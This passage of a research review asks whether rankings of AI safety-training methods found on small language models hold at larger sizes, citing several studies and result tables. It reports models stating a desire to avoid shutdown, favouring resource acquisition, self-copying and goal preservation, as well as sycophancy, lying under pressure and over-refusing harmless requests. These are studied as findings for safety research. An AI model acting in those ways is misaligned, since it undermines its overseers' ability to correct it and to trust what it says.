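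Model size did affect another comparison in the paper, between imitation learning and training models to rank answers. Ranking was more accurate on tasks with many grades of quality, such as judging summaries, and its lead tended to grow with size. The two methods performed about equally well on tasks with only right and wrong answers. These experiments measured how well models judge answers, though, not how safely they behave.

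In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models over the same range of sizes. Small models lost a lot of accuracy on a set of language tests. The 13B and 52B models gained accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed level when examples were included. Bai and colleagues warned that work on small models alone could lead to "erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated".

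Model size may not be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have suited large models better, because people mostly judged answers written by 52B models. Their tests also listed the answer options, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The gains were measured against the raw pretrained model, so they include any benefit from learning to follow instructions.

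Small models were also more sensitive to tuning. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness data ten times as much weight in training their reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by 1.5% at 52 billion. A poorly chosen setting can therefore make a method look worse on a small model than on a large one.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, each with six amounts of RLHF, from none to 1,000 steps. The RLHF rewarded helpfulness but not harmlessness.

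Sycophancy rose with model size. The 52B models agreed with the user in more than 90% of answers about philosophy and language research, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. In the formula, a(N) changed a lot while the differences between arms stayed small. A strong trend with size therefore doesn't mean that the choice between arms matters.

More RLHF increased models' stated desire to avoid shutdown. Larger models also tended to give more answers that favoured acquiring resources or preserving their goals. These were answers to written questions, and Perez and colleagues caution that a model can state a desire without having one.

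The sycophancy trend may not hold for newer models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance to sycophancy increased roughly with the logarithm of size in five Qwen models from 2B to 14B. But those models came from three generations of RLHF, so the newer training could explain part of the increase.

### Recent comparisons of safety methods

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two models that their developer had already post-trained. The table averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusals on harmless requests, so lower is better. Beacon, the paper's own method, adds examples of safe answers to GRPO, among other changes.

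| Arm | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| Beacon | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| SafeKey | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| STAR-1 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| SafePath | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 15.5 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| SafeChain | 31.6 | 29.4 |

Twenty-five of the 28 pairs of methods keep the same order at both sizes, and the two best and two worst methods keep their ranks. GRPO moves the most. It is worse than the starting model at 4B but better at the other size, so a developer who tested only the 4B model might have rejected it.

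GRPO's poor result at 4B comes from StrongREJECT, where its share of harmful answers rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. The share fell on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and at 8B it fell on all three tests. Such a large jump on one test needs a repeat run with new seeds before anyone attributes it to model size.

The agreement between the two sizes is also limited evidence, because 8B is only twice 4B. A lead that shrinks by 4 points with each tenfold increase in size would shrink by only 1.2 points from 4B to 8B, too little to close the gap of more than 10 points between the two best methods and the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues covered a wider range, from 1.5B to 14B, and their SAVeR² method was the safest at every size. In both studies, the researchers' own method consistently ranked first, so neither is a neutral test of whether rankings hold across sizes.

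The order of the methods changed more in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google, 2025), which used four Gemma models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters and the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study compared bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) with a version that works on internal activations, with DPO, and with SFT on answers from an older model. BCT collects the model's answers to ordinary questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's preferred wrong answer.

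BCT beat SFT on the older answers for all five models, except for a tie on sycophancy at 2B. DPO was extremely effective against sycophancy on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, so poor tuning is less likely to explain this change in order than it was to explain Li's reversal. But Gemini 2.5 Flash differs from Gemma 2 2B in generation and earlier training as well as size, so the change can't be attributed to size alone.

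*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) matches the shutdown questions more closely. It compares the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 at 4B and 30B on scenarios about a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself and similar behaviour. Each scenario ends with a short instruction that either encourages or forbids such behaviour. The table shows how often each model proposed or endorsed the behaviour.

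| Instruction | 4B Instruct | 4B Thinking | 30B Instruct | 30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages it | 71.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 73.2% |
| Forbids it | 4.2% | 9.9% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Instruct was safer at both sizes when the instruction forbade the behaviour. When the instruction encouraged it, Instruct was safer at 4B and Thinking was safer at 30B. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the percentages are based on only 71 scored answers per model, and the gaps of 10 and 8 points amount to seven and six answers. The 30B model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it differs from the 4B model in more than size.

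Other studies vary size but not method. *LSSF* (2026) reports that its technique for restoring safety reached a 99% refusal rate on Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B and 14B. The comparison includes no other method, and a second good method would have looked the same because the scores are so close to the maximum. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to Llama and Qwen models and found that model family mattered more than size. Surveys of released models add little, because the models' training varies along with their size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and safety, and larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most open families.

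### What small runs can predict

Researchers have studied prediction from small runs much more thoroughly for pretraining data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. They checked whether the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters, using average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

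Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs. With 25 collections there are 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions were wrong, compared with 150 for guessing. That success rate is useful for a first selection but risky to rely on when choosing between two close candidates.

Magnusson and colleagues also fitted curves to results from several sizes and extended them to 1 billion parameters. None of the eight versions gave better decisions for the same compute than a ranking at one small size. This is a little surprising, since a ranking at one size can never predict a crossing. They infer that real crossings were fairly rare, although the measured trends often crossed and noise made the real ones hard to identify.

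The success rate depended heavily on the test. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave reliable predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was almost useless for prediction until models reached the target size. On two coding tests, small models solved too few problems to show which collection was better. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct solution, the small models' results identified the better collection about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

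Perez and colleagues report something similar for behaviour. They checked whether smaller models leaned the same way as the 52B model on 133 traits, including political views and stated desire for power.

| Smaller model | Agreement with 52B, pretrained only | Agreement with 52B, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 810M | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| 3.5B | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| 6.4B | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| 22B | 96.2% | 95.5% |

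The smallest models were worse predictors of the 52B model after RLHF, but the 6.4B model still agreed with it on more than 90% of traits. These figures compare different sizes trained with one recipe, so they do not show whether the better of two recipes at one size is also better at another. Models from both recipes could lean the same way on a trait at every size, even if which recipe does better changes with size.

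### Tests that small models cannot understand

To misbehave in a deception or shutdown test, a model may have to understand that someone plans to replace it, recognise an action that would prevent this, and carry it out. A model that can't do all three will look safe however it was trained. If two methods both show zero misconduct on a 1B model for this reason, that isn't evidence that they would perform equally on a model that can do all three.

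Perez and colleagues faced a simpler form of this problem. Their smaller models often chose the same answer whatever the question, which gives a score of 50% on a balanced test. So when they used small models to predict large ones, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. That works for multiple-choice questions, but an agent can commit sabotage in many ways over many steps, so researchers have no single answer whose probability they can measure. *aiXamine* (2026) likewise concludes from released models that complex safety behaviour may require a minimum size.

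Limited knowledge can raise a model's honesty score. *The MASK Benchmark* counts a model's answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers to neutral questions. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and an example in which the model has no consistent belief cannot count as a lie. In the following invented case, two models are equally likely to contradict a belief they hold.

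| Out of 100 examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent belief | 50 | 90 |
| Lies | 25 | 45 |
| Honesty score | 75% | 55% |
| Lies as a share of beliefs | 50% | 50% |

This could explain part of the benchmark's finding that models trained with more compute were more accurate but not more honest. The 27 models also came from five families with different post-training, so N and m changed together. The correlation therefore doesn't estimate a(N) or the effect of any method. The benchmark's developers attribute higher honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning, rather than to capability alone.

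Trends with model size can also reverse. *The MASK Benchmark* notes that scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often. Scores then rose with still larger models, so extrapolating from the early results would have predicted the wrong trend.

Before using small models to choose a safety method, researchers can check that the models answer factual questions about the scenario correctly and that the untreated model misbehaves often enough for an improvement to show. The smallest model that passes both checks is a sensible place to start the comparison. Repeating the comparison at two or more larger sizes, with several seeds at each, would give an estimate of how one method's lead changes with size and some indication of whether that change is linear.
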